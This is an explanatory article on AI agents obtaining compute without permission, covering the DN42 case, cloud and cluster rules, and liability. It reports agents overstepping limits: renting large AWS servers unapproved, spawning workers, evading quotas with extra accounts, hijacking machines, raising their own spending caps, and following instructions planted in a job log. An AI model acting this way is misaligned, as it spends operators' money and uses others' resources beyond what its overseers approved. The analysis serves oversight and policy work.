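# Unauthorised compute acquisition by AI agents: the rules of hosts and platforms, the known cases, and enforcement

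## What it means for an agent to acquire compute without permission

An AI agent acquires compute without permission when it obtains computing power that the people responsible for the agent, or for the computing power, have not allowed it to have. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or calling online services. Compute is processing capacity in any form, including servers, graphics processors, job time on a research cluster, and paid access to a hosted AI model. The access an agent needs for its work often also lets it start another server, so the problem can arise in ordinary office or laboratory work without an attacker.

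### How an agent obtains compute

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines the kind of agent most relevant here as a large language model and surrounding software that together run a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model does the planning, while the software turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and can pause the loop until a person approves the next step. A chatbot without this loop can at most recommend a bigger server, whereas an agent can start the server, notice that the job is still slow, and start another.

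The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. The host is the company or institution that supplies compute. Cloud hosts have built their business on selling compute without a salesperson having to approve the sale. NIST, the US standards agency, defined cloud computing in 2011 as access to shared computing resources that customers can obtain with "minimal management effort or service provider interaction".

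The steps at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, are typical. A customer opens an account with an email address and a valid form of payment. The customer then has credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission. A program uses a credential to request a server. Large requests are so routine that AWS advises customers who want 500 servers to request them in five batches of 100. A server is ready for use once it reaches the "running" state. According to AWS's documentation page *Launch an Amazon EC2 instance*, charges continue while the server is running, even if it is idle. The bill normally comes monthly, so an agent can finish its work weeks before anyone sees what it cost.

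Hosts restrict customers through quotas and acceptable use policies. A quota limits how much compute one account, project or user may have, and software can enforce it immediately. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* describes default limits for each region in which an account operates, and a request that would exceed one fails. An acceptable use policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the service. The AWS policy forbids, among other things, violating the rights of others or the security of any computer or network. Such a policy does not stop a command from running, so the host has to notice the violation and act on it.

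### Three permissions

The operator's approval means that the person or organisation behind the agent agreed to the purchase or action itself. The host's permission depends on its rules, including quotas and the acceptable use policy. The resource owner's consent comes from whoever holds the right to use a particular machine, account or allocation.

One party can fill more than one of these roles. A company that rents a server for its own agent is both the operator and, while the rental lasts, the resource owner. At a university, the roles may be split among three parties, with a student running the agent, a computing centre hosting the cluster, and a research group owning the allocation of job time. Permission from one of them does not bind the others, so the student cannot authorise the agent to use another group's allocation.

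Approval is the vaguest of the three, because operators give it in ordinary language and rarely anticipate every case. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports a case in which an agent went from installing software inside one project to installing it across the whole system, and then attempted administrator operations, without rechecking its authorisation at any of these steps. The researcher in charge noticed after twelve minutes and told it to stop. The agent said it had taken the word "continue" as authorisation. A model's account of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, but the sequence of actions is on record, and a later review found 107 unauthorised directories of add-on skills. This agent installed software and did not acquire servers, but an agent could buy compute after misreading an instruction in the same way.

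Paying for a server does not mean that the account holder approved it. The AWS customer agreement makes the account holder responsible for everything that happens under the account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", except where AWS's own breach caused it. The account holder can therefore be responsible to AWS for a server that nobody approved.

### Why a valid credential settles none of them

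When a system accepts a credential, it has established that the credential matches an account and that the account may make the request. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines what these checks miss on research clusters, where an agent commonly acts under its user's own login. Suppose a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The job's log contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and launches an unrelated job. The scheduler, the software that assigns work to the cluster's machines, may record only permitted activity by that user. Authentication has confirmed the user's identity, file permissions have confirmed what the account may reach, and the quota system has counted the hours, but none of these controls has information about the task the user set.

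Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent", though security writers more often use "hijacked" for a machine. The logical point does not depend on how often this happens, which the paper cannot show because it sets out a threat and a research plan without reporting attack rates.

Keeping the credential secret does not prevent unauthorised use either. An agent may refuse to reveal a key and still use it to carry out an outsider's request, as *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) points out, and it may decline to hand over access to graphics processors while running someone else's work on them. A login check does not capture where a task came from, who owns the resource or what the action is for, and the security meaning of an action depends on all three, according to the paper.

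An agent can hold a working credential without the host's permission or the owner's consent. Keys from an account opened in breach of the host's rules work until the host closes the account, and a stolen password gives the same access as one the owner shared. Standards bodies have not resolved this problem. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification, authentication and authorisation as separate problems. In February 2026 they were still asking the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action.

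### Renting, spawning, limit evasion and hijacking

Agents can acquire compute in four ways. Renting is paying a host for compute. Spawning is when an existing agent starts further processes, jobs, servers or subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs). Limit evasion is obtaining more compute than a quota allows, for example by spreading use over several accounts. Hijacking is using a machine or account without the resource owner's consent. Any of the first three may be proper. The table shows which permission is typically missing when each is improper.

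| Act | Operator's approval | Host's permission | Resource owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Typically missing | Usually present | Present, since the host is selling the use |
| Spawning | Typically missing | Present within quotas and job rules, missing beyond them | Missing only if the work runs on someone else's allocation |
| Limit evasion | Varies | Typically missing | Rarely a separate issue |
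| Hijacking | Usually missing, and no remedy if present | Usually missing | Typically missing |

The four are easier to compare in an invented example. At 9 p.m., an operator tells an agent to clean a large set of sales records by 7 a.m. The agent has one rented server and a credential for the company's cloud account. A few minutes in, it works out that the job will take twenty hours.

The agent could rent a server four times as fast and finish with time to spare. The host has no objection, and no third party's machine is involved. Only the operator's approval is missing, because the operator said one server and meant the one already running. If the instructions had included "spend up to fifty dollars if you need to", the same command would have been authorised as long as the rental stayed within that limit.

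The agent could instead split the records into fifty parts and start fifty workers, each on a server of the original size. Twenty hours of work spread over fifty machines takes 24 minutes, and if the agent shuts them all down promptly, the bill is close to that of the slow run. The operator may still object for reasons other than cost. The company's data is now on fifty machines, and because the quota applies to the whole account, the host may refuse a colleague's request for a server that evening. Again, the agent lacks the operator's approval. On a university cluster that caps jobs per user, it could also lack the host's permission to run fifty workers.

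Suppose a host gives each customer one small free server, and an agent gets a second by signing up again under a new email address. This costs the company nothing, but the host hasn't permitted it, and the operator cannot give permission on the host's behalf. GitHub, a service that stores and manages software code, has such a rule. It allows each person or legal entity one free account and bans accounts registered by bots. The same person may also keep one free machine account for automated tasks, provided a human sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. An agent working through that account would be within the rules, but an agent that had registered the account itself would not, even though the login might look the same in both cases.

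AWS goes at the problem through purpose. Its agreement bars use "intended to avoid incurring fees or exceeding usage limits or quotas", which is loosely drafted, though the aim is clear enough. A spending limit would be no help against free accounts. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a task that permits one active worker and an agent that enrols four free ones under four aliases; the total price is zero, so a check on the budget finds nothing wrong. (Their larger subject is the gap between buying a resource and being allowed to use it.)

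Finally, the agent might find a working password for a stranger's computer in a public file, log in, and run half the job there. The owner has not consented, and the operator could not consent on the owner's behalf, even by telling the agent to "use any machine you can find". If the agent is working from an AWS server, it also lacks the host's permission, because the AWS policy forbids customers to use its service to violate the security of anyone else's computer.

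### Waste, automatic scaling and self-replication

Wasted compute can look like unauthorised compute on a bill. If the agent finishes at three in the morning and leaves its one approved server idling until noon, the company pays for nine hours it didn't need. This is only waste, because the operator approved the server, the host is willing to charge for it, and nobody else's property is involved. If the operator had said to shut the server down by four, the hours after that would be unauthorised.

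Automatic scaling adds servers with no person present, but it is authorised because the operator has approved the limits in advance. In the service that AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?* describes, the operator sets a minimum and a maximum number of servers for a group, and the software keeps the group within that range as the load changes. If the maximum is ten, an agent can let the group grow from three servers to ten without acquiring anything improperly. But if the agent raises the maximum to sixty, it makes a decision that belongs to the operator, unless the operator has delegated that decision.

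An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, including its model, on another machine. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "autonomous replication" to mean a broader ability to make money to fund operations, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies, and adapt to obstacles, all without human help. Compute acquisition is one part of that ability. The fifty workers in the example are not a case of self-replication, because they run a data-cleaning script and contain no copy of the agent. Fifty subagents would not count either if they all called the same hosted model, because the model would not have been copied to another machine. Replication can also be authorised, as when researchers use their own machines to test whether agents can do it.

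### Why extra compute is useful, and what does not follow

More compute helps with almost any task because work finishes sooner, several approaches can run at once, and a spare server can take over if another crashes. Grey and Segerie give the example of a supply-chain management system that favours keeping its own dedicated computing resources because they let it respond faster, without any desire for power in a human sense. They also cite a hide-and-seek experiment in which software agents scored points only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers.

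Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as having resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the idea's most prominent statements to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argues that because such goals would help many agents, many agents are likely to pursue them.

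Thorstad (2026) objects to that step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many things, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a larger server would help with the data job, but an agent that also gives weight to the budget, or to the words "one server", may still leave it alone and report that it cannot meet the deadline.

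Thorstad's objection may not apply to small acquisitions of compute. He disputes the claim that AI systems will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, but he grants that most people pursue money in modest ways. Renting a server is a modest way and takes far less disregard for others than a bank robbery, so doubts about the catastrophic claim do little to weaken the claim that agents will acquire resources in everyday ways. Part of his evidence is also weak for this purpose, because it is GPT-4o's refusal when he asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. A chat reply about an atrocity is a poor guide to what an agent does with a cloud credential and a deadline.

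Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility, and draws its utility function at random to represent ignorance of its final goals. Roughly, an intermediate goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without some knowledge of its final goals. Spending the budget on a faster server tonight and keeping it for next week may well be two options that cannot be ranked this way, because each gives the agent means that the other lacks.

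The fact that an agent acquired compute is weak evidence of why it did so. If fifty servers appear on a company's account, the agent may have been trying to meet a deadline, may have misread an instruction to "continue", or may have followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a log. The host's billing records would look the same in each case.

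## Renting servers the operator did not approve

Renting is the easiest way for an agent to get more compute than its operator intended, because its credential works, the host wants the sale, and the purchase doesn't require the operator's approval. In the best-documented case, from May 2026, a hobbyist's agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531 in about a day.

### The DN42 case

DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a private network where volunteers practise the routing and naming techniques used to run the internet's backbone. Newcomers join by reading a guide and filing a pull request, a proposed change to a shared set of files. Nearly everything known about the case comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), which reproduces the agent's messages and the volunteers' chat logs.

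On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request in DN42's project tracker and introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent". Its user, JertLinc, had asked it to join the network and get fully connected so that it could "create an index of the network". It wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories (the shared folders that hold the project's files), so it asked for an administrator to do the registration. It also gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it could not write code without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask for that permission.

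The operator said yes, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance and based on Lan Tian's account. The agent then filed a pull request proposing to scan DN42's whole block of private addresses every hour from five large AWS servers, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It wrote that this would keep its data gathering "unobtrusive". Many participants have connections of between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second, so the servers' combined bandwidth would have been a hundred times that of the fastest of those connections.

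The agent proposed to check all the addresses in the block every hour, which no amount of spending could have made possible. The block contains about 2^120 addresses, or 2^56 standard subnets of 2^64 addresses each. One volunteer estimated that checking a single subnet at full speed would take on the order of a thousand years.

It did not wait for the volunteers' answer before renting. It told them repeatedly that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", and offered this as a reason to hurry. By then the volunteers had reached what Lan Tian calls a silent consensus to waste the agent's tokens and its AWS money. They asked it for long calculations, and one of them sent it to a page of machine-generated nonsense designed to clog an AI system's input. (The agent reported that the page contained random words and no feedback it could act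 on.)

After about a day the operator stopped the agent, writing "the cost too high and much charges on card". In the same message, the operator asked the volunteers to merge the pull request and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The DN42 mailing list then received an emailed request for cryptocurrency donations to cover $6,531.30, but the volunteers declined to donate. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

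Five servers running for 24 hours do not explain a $6,531 bill. That would be about $54 per server per hour, many times what AWS charges for a machine of this kind. The operator's later explanation fits the figure better. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, reports that the operator blamed repeated deployments of one CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds a set of servers and supporting services. Each deployment duplicated everything in the template. One volunteer wrote of "30 aws servers". The volunteers' efforts to run up the bill may also have added to it, but the amount is unknown without an itemised bill. The most expensive mistake was probably retrying the deployment without checking what the previous attempt had left running, and the oversized machines made each retry more expensive.

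Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. At $10 a month, the original bill would have covered more than fifty years. Cross gives no calculation, and no server could have carried out the scan in the pull request, but the estimate is reasonable for the task the operator actually set. DN42's members often scan the network, and its rules require them to announce a scan beforehand, let others opt out and keep to a moderate rate. One volunteer also asked whether public routing records and registry tools already amounted to an index.

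Kelly points out that readers need a login to see the original request and that the donation email is missing from the public archive, so the only evidence for the bill and its reduction is the operator's own statements, as Lan Tian relayed them. One reader wondered whether the story was "an extraordinary piece of performance art". Later retellings have added errors. Cross wrongly names Lan Tian as the operator. Cross also describes scanning traffic reaching the network, but the servers had probably never connected to DN42, because the operator was still asking for the registration to go through after stopping the agent.

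### Why nothing stopped the agent

The agent's instructions are known only from its own messages, in which it mentioned a task, a deadline and a ban on writing code in repositories, but nothing about money. It took the ban seriously enough to ask a stranger for help and then to ask its operator for permission. It was less cautious about renting servers. It apparently had no similar rule about that, and it rented them without asking.

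It is less clear that the operator had refused anything. The operator approved some use of AWS by handing over an AWS key for this task, and the later complaint was about the cost. The purchase did not contradict an instruction, but it went beyond any approval the operator knowingly gave. Nothing in the record suggests that the operator had agreed to five large machines, let alone several copies of them.

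The promise of a "restricted aws key" next time implies that the first key could start servers freely. AWS sets its main server quota in virtual processors. Five machines of the type the agent named have 240 in total, so the account's quota was at least that high if the agent described them correctly. The blog post based on Lan Tian's account blames the operator for not setting a billing alarm, but Kelly notes that the public record does not show whether any alert existed. An alert might still have come too late, because AWS's billing data can be many hours old. By Lan Tian's account, the operator finally noticed because of a series of charges on the card.

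The volunteers who could see that the plan was absurd had no access to the AWS account, and several of them preferred to make the plan more expensive. They had no authority to shut the agent down, and much of what they sent it was deliberate nonsense. The agent stopped when the operator stopped it. The record therefore doesn't support Cross's reading of the agent's persistence as resistance to shutdown.

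### Who pays for a purchase nobody approved

The operator reportedly argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The AWS customer agreement gives little support to that argument. Section 2.1 makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, including acts by "a third party (including your contractors, agents or End Users)". The word "agents" there has its older meaning of people who act for someone else, but this matters little because the clause covers all account activity.

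Section 3.1 also requires customers to pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so they cannot withhold part of the bill over a complaint. If the default card fails, AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account, and it may add interest of 1.5% a month, or about $98 a month on the original DN42 bill. Section 9.2 caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to the customer's duty to pay for usage, so a hobbyist who normally spends $20 a month would still owe the full $6,531.

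Under section 7.1, the customer must also defend AWS against third-party claims that arise from activity under the account, and the liability cap doesn't apply there either. If the scan had gone ahead and knocked out other people's connections, and one of those people had sued AWS, the operator could have owed AWS its legal costs on top of the bill.

These clauses settle the matter only between AWS and its customer. They do not determine whether the operator can recover the money from whoever built or sold the agent, or whether an employer can recover it from the employee who set the agent running. The exception in section 2.1 covers losses that AWS causes by breaching the agreement, so it would not normally apply to losses from an agent's bad judgement. AWS may suspend an account if it reasonably suspects fraud or a security risk, but the suspension clause does not oblige it to step in when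 spending jumps. Nothing in the sections on fees and liability entitles a customer to a reduction because an agent made the purchase. AWS reportedly took 71% off the DN42 bill, but that looks like goodwill, and other customers cannot count on it.

Hosts have begun to write terms for agents. Cloudways (2026), a hosting service owned by DigitalOcean, rents out servers with agent software already installed, and its customers supply their own key to a hosted AI model. Its terms of October 2026 make the customer responsible for "all charges incurred as a result of actions taken by your agent". This is broader than the AWS clause because it covers the agent's spending anywhere, not just in one account. A separate clause makes the customer responsible for overruns, "runaway workflows" and sudden spikes in the model provider's bill. If an agent on a Cloudways server rented machines from AWS, AWS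 would bill its own account holder under its own contract. In practice, the Cloudways clause would stop the Cloudways customer from asking Cloudways to share the cost.

Cloudways' terms also cover approval, which the AWS clause does not address. A customer can connect an agent to Cloudways' controls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. A customer who does this authorises the agent "to perform all actions through that integration", including deleting servers. The contract therefore treats the decision to give an agent access as advance approval of everything the access allows. Few operators would describe their decision that way. The clause works as a rule for who pays, but it is a poor definition of approval between an operator and an agent.

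The same terms require customers to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", but give no standard for what is appropriate. Cloudways also supplies ready-made instruction files for agents, and warns that any limits in them are "guidance to the agent only" and may not be followed. A line such as "never spend more than $20" would therefore work only if the agent followed it. Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026) similarly make customers solely responsible for actions its AI service takes on their behalf. Customers also promise, before anyone knows what those actions will be, that they have all the permissions the actions need.

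### Whether an agent may open an account

The DN42 agent used its operator's existing account. An agent without access to one might try to open its own, which some hosts allow and others don't.

GitHub bans bots from registering accounts, whether free or paid. It makes an exception for machine accounts, but a human must register them. Several people may direct the machine afterwards, but the owner remains ultimately responsible, so GitHub always has a person to hold to the contract. The rule does not require that person to monitor the agent or to know what it has done.

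The AWS agreement has no equivalent sentence about humans. It requires customers to be lawfully able to enter into contracts, and anyone who signs up on behalf of a company must have authority to bind it. The agreement takes effect when the customer clicks to accept or first uses the service. Software can do either, and contract law determines whether its click binds the operator.

On 30 April, by contrast, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, and the payments company Stripe began letting agents create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and put an application online. After the user signs in to Stripe, the agent picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and sends back a credential that the agent can use immediately. Stripe also passes on a payment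 token, so the agent never handles a card number. A human must accept Cloudflare's terms, and must add a payment method if none is on file, but Cloudflare requires no other human step.

Cloudflare and GitHub both want a known human behind the account, but they differ in how much that human needs to know. In Cloudflare's version, the account belongs to the user and the agent fills in the forms. The command-line tool that Stripe provides for these purchases has one option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting and another that answers confirmation prompts automatically. Stripe lists agents among the intended users of such options. When an agent uses them, the human may have accepted the terms only by letting the agent run the tool. In its guide for agents, Stripe tells them to check the catalogue first and not to send users to sign up by hand.

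### What the spending limits cover

Cloudflare anticipated worries about large bills. By default, Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month with any one provider. If that limit had applied to the DN42 agent's AWS purchases, it would have cut the loss by more than 98%.

However, Stripe applies the limit to each provider separately, even when the user sets what the tool calls a global limit, so it does not cap total spending. The catalogue has more than 60 providers, and an agent that spent $100 with each of 60 could run up $6,000 in a month, not far short of the DN42 bill. That is a theoretical maximum, and many of the providers sell things like email or analytics, but several are hosts or sell access to AI models. To cap the total, the user has to set a limit for every provider and make sure the limits add up to the budget. Stripe added these individual limits in June 2026, along with a combined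 view of spending.

The spending limit does appear to block purchases above it within a single provider. Kernel, which runs web browsers for agents, warns that the default limit is often $50 and that buying its $200 plan will fail until the developer raises it. Raising it takes one command in the same tool the agent uses to buy, and Stripe recommends that command on its help page for users whose limit is blocking a purchase. An agent that treats the refusal as an error and looks up how to fix it will find instructions for increasing its own budget. Operators who want the limit to hold have to prevent the agent from running that command or require a person to confirm it.

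Other services require no human involvement. They use x402, a payment standard that Coinbase created. Software pays for each request with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the buyer needs no prearranged account or key, and human confirmation is optional. Alchemy, which sells access to blockchain data, lets agents sign themselves up with as little as $1 and top up automatically when their credit runs low. Bankless reported in February 2026 that Conway Cloud sells servers and model access in the same way, with no identity check or human registration.

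Paying in advance limits the operator's loss to the money in the agent's wallet. An operator who puts in $20 can lose only $20, whereas the DN42 operator had an open-ended debt. But the host has no named customer to contact if the agent misuses the server, and a clause like section 2.1 is of little use without one. The wallet is also a weak limit if the agent can earn money, because it can then spend more than the operator put in. Bankless describes Conway's agent template, the Automaton, as a program that must earn enough to keep running and stops when its balance reaches zero.

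### Hard cases

In a variant of the sales-records example, the agent again has until 7 a.m. to clean the records and one server that is too slow, but the operator has told it to "do whatever it takes". The sensible reading allows modest spending in proportion to the task and requires the agent to ask before spending more. People who use the phrase at work are expressing urgency about a job whose value both sides know. A contractor who heard it from a customer with a leaking tap would not order a new bathroom. Still, the phrase literally covers any purchase, and an operator who says it while handing over an unrestricted key has little ground to complain about a $15 server. Asking about a larger sum takes one message, and the DN42 agent had already shown that it could send one. The case is harder if the operator doesn't reply, since at 2 a.m. they may be asleep. Even then, a missed deadline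 usually costs the operator less than an open-ended bill, and an operator who would lose more from the delay can set a spending limit in advance.

An agent can also rent the wrong server while staying within its budget. Suppose the operator allows fifty dollars for a faster server, and the agent spends thirty on one in another country, although company rules require customer records to stay in the home country. A spending limit would not prevent this, and neither would Cloudways, which leaves the customer to choose a lawful location. Whether the purchase was unauthorised depends on what the operator approved. It was unauthorised if the operator had named a country or given the agent the company's rules. If the operator had mentioned only the fifty dollars, the agent was allowed to make the purchase but chose badly. The harm to the company may be the same, but the remedy in that case is to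 give the agent better instructions.

A spending limit of zero does not give an agent permission to sign up for free services. These services produce no bill for the operator to notice, and Stripe's *projects billing* page requires a payment method only before a paid plan, so an agent may be able to collect free plans from several providers without touching the budget. The operator still acquires an account with a company they may never have heard of, under terms they have not read, and the sales records may now be on that company's machines. The agent may also have used up an allowance the operator wanted for something else, such as the single free machine account that GitHub permits.

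Even if the operator wakes up, finds the records clean and is delighted with the $15 server, the purchase was unauthorised, because at midnight the agent had no approval and could not know that it would get any. Whether later approval can bind someone to an earlier contract is a separate legal question. The operator can authorise the same purchase in future by setting a rule, such as allowing the agent to spend up to $20 a night.

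The public record is a poor guide to how often agents make small purchases that nobody approved. An operator who is pleased with the result is unlikely to report that an agent spent $15 without asking. The DN42 purchase became public because it was enormous and because the agent had spent a day pestering strangers.

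## Starting more jobs, subagents or accounts than the rules allow

On a shared research computer, an agent can use far more compute than its operator intended, without buying anything, by starting more work under the operator's existing login. Research computing centres have written the most explicit rules about this, and several of them name AI agents. Commercial hosts mostly rely on older clauses about quotas, accounts and load, which apply to both people and programs.

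### Agents on research clusters

Users of a research cluster log in to a few login nodes, where they edit files and prepare work. To run heavy calculations, they submit a job to the scheduler, which runs it on compute nodes. Each project has an allocation, usually in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour), which its jobs use up.

The strictest rules come from Arizona. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a policy page for users of its clusters, contains a table that comes down to this:

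| Use of AI | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training models, or running a language model or chatbot | Permitted |
| Coding assistant that suggests or edits code while the user supervises | Permitted |
| Agent that runs commands the user has reviewed and approved | Permitted with restrictions |
| Agent that submits or runs jobs by itself | Prohibited |
| Agent that controls commands, files or other resources unattended | Prohibited |
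| Agent that repeats a cycle of work by itself | Prohibited |
| Agent that starts or runs subagents by itself | Prohibited |
| Heavy agent work on login nodes | Prohibited |
| Destructive or high-impact operations without supervision | Prohibited |

Most of the rules in the table depend on whether a person has approved the action. The full text of the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* defines an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent repeatedly acts "without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal or threshold that the user set. Its examples include an agent that resubmits jobs based on earlier results, and one that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and tries again, which is how most coding agents work when left unattended. Users may still run a language model on the compute nodes, but the agent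 rules apply once they let the model execute commands.

Arizona does not count instructions in a prompt as human oversight. A user who tells an agent to "submit no more than ten jobs" and then leaves it to work alone would break the rules even if the agent stays within that limit. Staff may also stop work that looks like the product of an unsupervised agent before finding out what the user intended.

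Four other American centres let agents work on their clusters under certain conditions. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, allows coding agents for authorised project work. It holds users responsible for what the agents do and forbids agents to bypass access controls. NERSC also says a main agent works better when it hands a narrow task, such as reading a long error log, to a subagent with a clear purpose and only the tools it needs. A user whose agent did this by itself would be breaking Arizona's rules.

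Purdue University's research computing centre, RCAC, lets agents submit jobs. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* requires agents to run any substantial calculation through the scheduler. It also tells users to have their agents set an explicit time limit on each job, so a job that an agent loses track of will end by itself. RCAC publishes the settings and instruction files it installs for agents on each cluster, and the settings block the most dangerous operations outright.

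*Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), tells users not to turn on any mode in which the agent runs commands without asking. A person who reads the commands first can catch "a runaway qsub loop" before it starts (qsub submits a job). The document says anyone who wants an agent to run a large experiment should contact the help desk beforehand.

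CHTC, the Center for High Throughput Computing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants agents to help prepare and troubleshoot jobs. It tells users not to let agents run unattended for long periods or query the job queue in tight loops. It also doesn't accept "The agent did it" as an excuse for excessive use.

The centres give similar reasons for these rules. Everyone shares the login nodes, so an agent that compiles a large program there slows down all the other users. NCAR warns that agents often search the whole file tree to learn what is there, which on a shared file system floods the servers that track everyone's files with requests. Allocations are fixed, so any core-hours an agent wastes leave the research group with fewer for its work. NCAR adds that an agent can use up core-hours without the user noticing, and Purdue notes that agents can issue commands faster than anyone can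 read them.

Arizona's other reason is that an agent's behaviour can be hard to reconstruct after an incident. As in Li's example of planted instructions, the cluster's records may show only permitted activity by the user. An agent given the same instructions may also act differently the second time, so staff may not be able to reproduce a failure as they could by rerunning a faulty script. This is a sensible worry, but none of the five centres gives a count of incidents to support its rules. The rules are precautions, and it is too early to say which set works best.

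### Approval, sandboxes and instruction files

The centres disagree about how much approval helps. Arizona and NCAR rely on a person reading commands before they run. NERSC warns of approval fatigue, in which a user who must approve many routine actions stops paying attention to them. It relies more on a sandbox, an enforced boundary around the files and network connections an agent can use. The agent must request approval to cross that boundary. NERSC says any process the agent starts should inherit the same boundary, because the agent could otherwise use that process to get around it.

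A sandbox around the agent's session does not automatically cover the jobs it submits, because the scheduler starts them on another machine. Approval is therefore still worth having for jobs, but it should cover all the jobs together. A single question about how many jobs the agent wants to run, for how long and on whose allocation would probably do more good than many questions about individual commands.

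NCAR and CHTC also suggest text for an instruction file that the agent reads before it starts. NCAR's example tells the agent to show the user every job script, wait for approval and not start many parallel processes. NCAR calls such a file the most reliable way to make an assistant follow its advice, but CHTC says the file is no substitute for reviewing what the agent does. CHTC is right to be more cautious, because the file, like Cloudways' ready-made instructions, works only if the agent follows it.

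Older rules cover some of the same conduct without mentioning agents. The *MSU AUP and ICER Guidelines*, from Michigan State University's computing institute, forbid users from getting around the job limits on its development machines or requesting more resources than a job needs. Service accounts are an approved route for automation at the University of Florida. UFIT Research Computing supports them on request, and they can run workflows with no person logged in. Staff then have a record of which accounts are automated and who asked for them, so they don't have to guess from the pattern of commands.

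### Quotas and extra accounts at commercial hosts

A commercial host has less reason to object to a large number of jobs, because it usually charges for them. It is more concerned about customers who take more than the contract provides, especially without paying. Hoody rents out computers for people to use with their AI tools, and offers a free one called the Free Machine. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 26 November, covers this kind of overuse in unusual detail.

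Clause 1.6(a) forbids customers from bypassing "any technical or contractual limitation", and its examples include quotas, rate limits and free-tier allowances. The word "contractual" extends the clause to limits that no software enforces. If a plan included one machine and a fault in the sign-up page let an agent claim three, the agent's operator would probably be in breach even though no technical barrier had stopped the agent.

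Hoody's clause 1.6(c) bars customers from opening multiple accounts to evade limits, get more Free Machines or return after a suspension. These bans depend on the customer's purpose, which is hard to prove. The clause also bars anyone from owning several free accounts that are not attached to a paid server, whether or not they have bypassed any technical limit. Hoody only has to count the accounts to enforce this second rule.

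Clause 1.6(f) of Hoody's terms forbids using automated systems, "including AI agents", to create accounts or "otherwise abuse the Services at scale". It is unclear whether "at scale" also applies to creating accounts. If it does, the clause covers only mass registration; otherwise, a customer may not ask an agent to open even one account. Clause 1.7.12 gives some support to the stricter reading, because it bans automated account creation aimed at Hoody's AI gateway (its connection to other companies' models) without mentioning scale. Customers can ask first, but only a written answer from Hoody Support counts as permission. Cloudflare, by contrast, has built a service that creates accounts for agents.

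Hoody's clause 1.6(i) forbids customers to use tunnels, port forwarding (redirecting traffic from one network port to another) or relays to get round rate limits and access controls. A tunnel carries one machine's traffic through another, so the traffic appears to come from the second machine's network address. Many services count requests by address, so an agent that spread its requests over ten tunnels could look like ten users and receive ten allowances. Hoody also forbids customers to pass its free AI access on to machines outside Hoody. Otherwise, a single free machine could give many servers elsewhere access to AI models.

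Hoody also limits load. Under clause 1.6(b), customers may not keep a processor at or near full capacity around the clock, even on a physical server they rent outright. Hoody allows bursts and occasional long jobs, so the twenty-hour job of cleaning sales records described earlier should be acceptable on a paid plan. It is doubtful on the Free Machine, where Hoody additionally bans continuous heavy computing.

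Hoody promises to use the smallest action that will fix a problem, starting with slowing the machine down. But it lists owning multiple free accounts among the grounds for immediate suspension or termination, and customers it terminates for cause may not register again.

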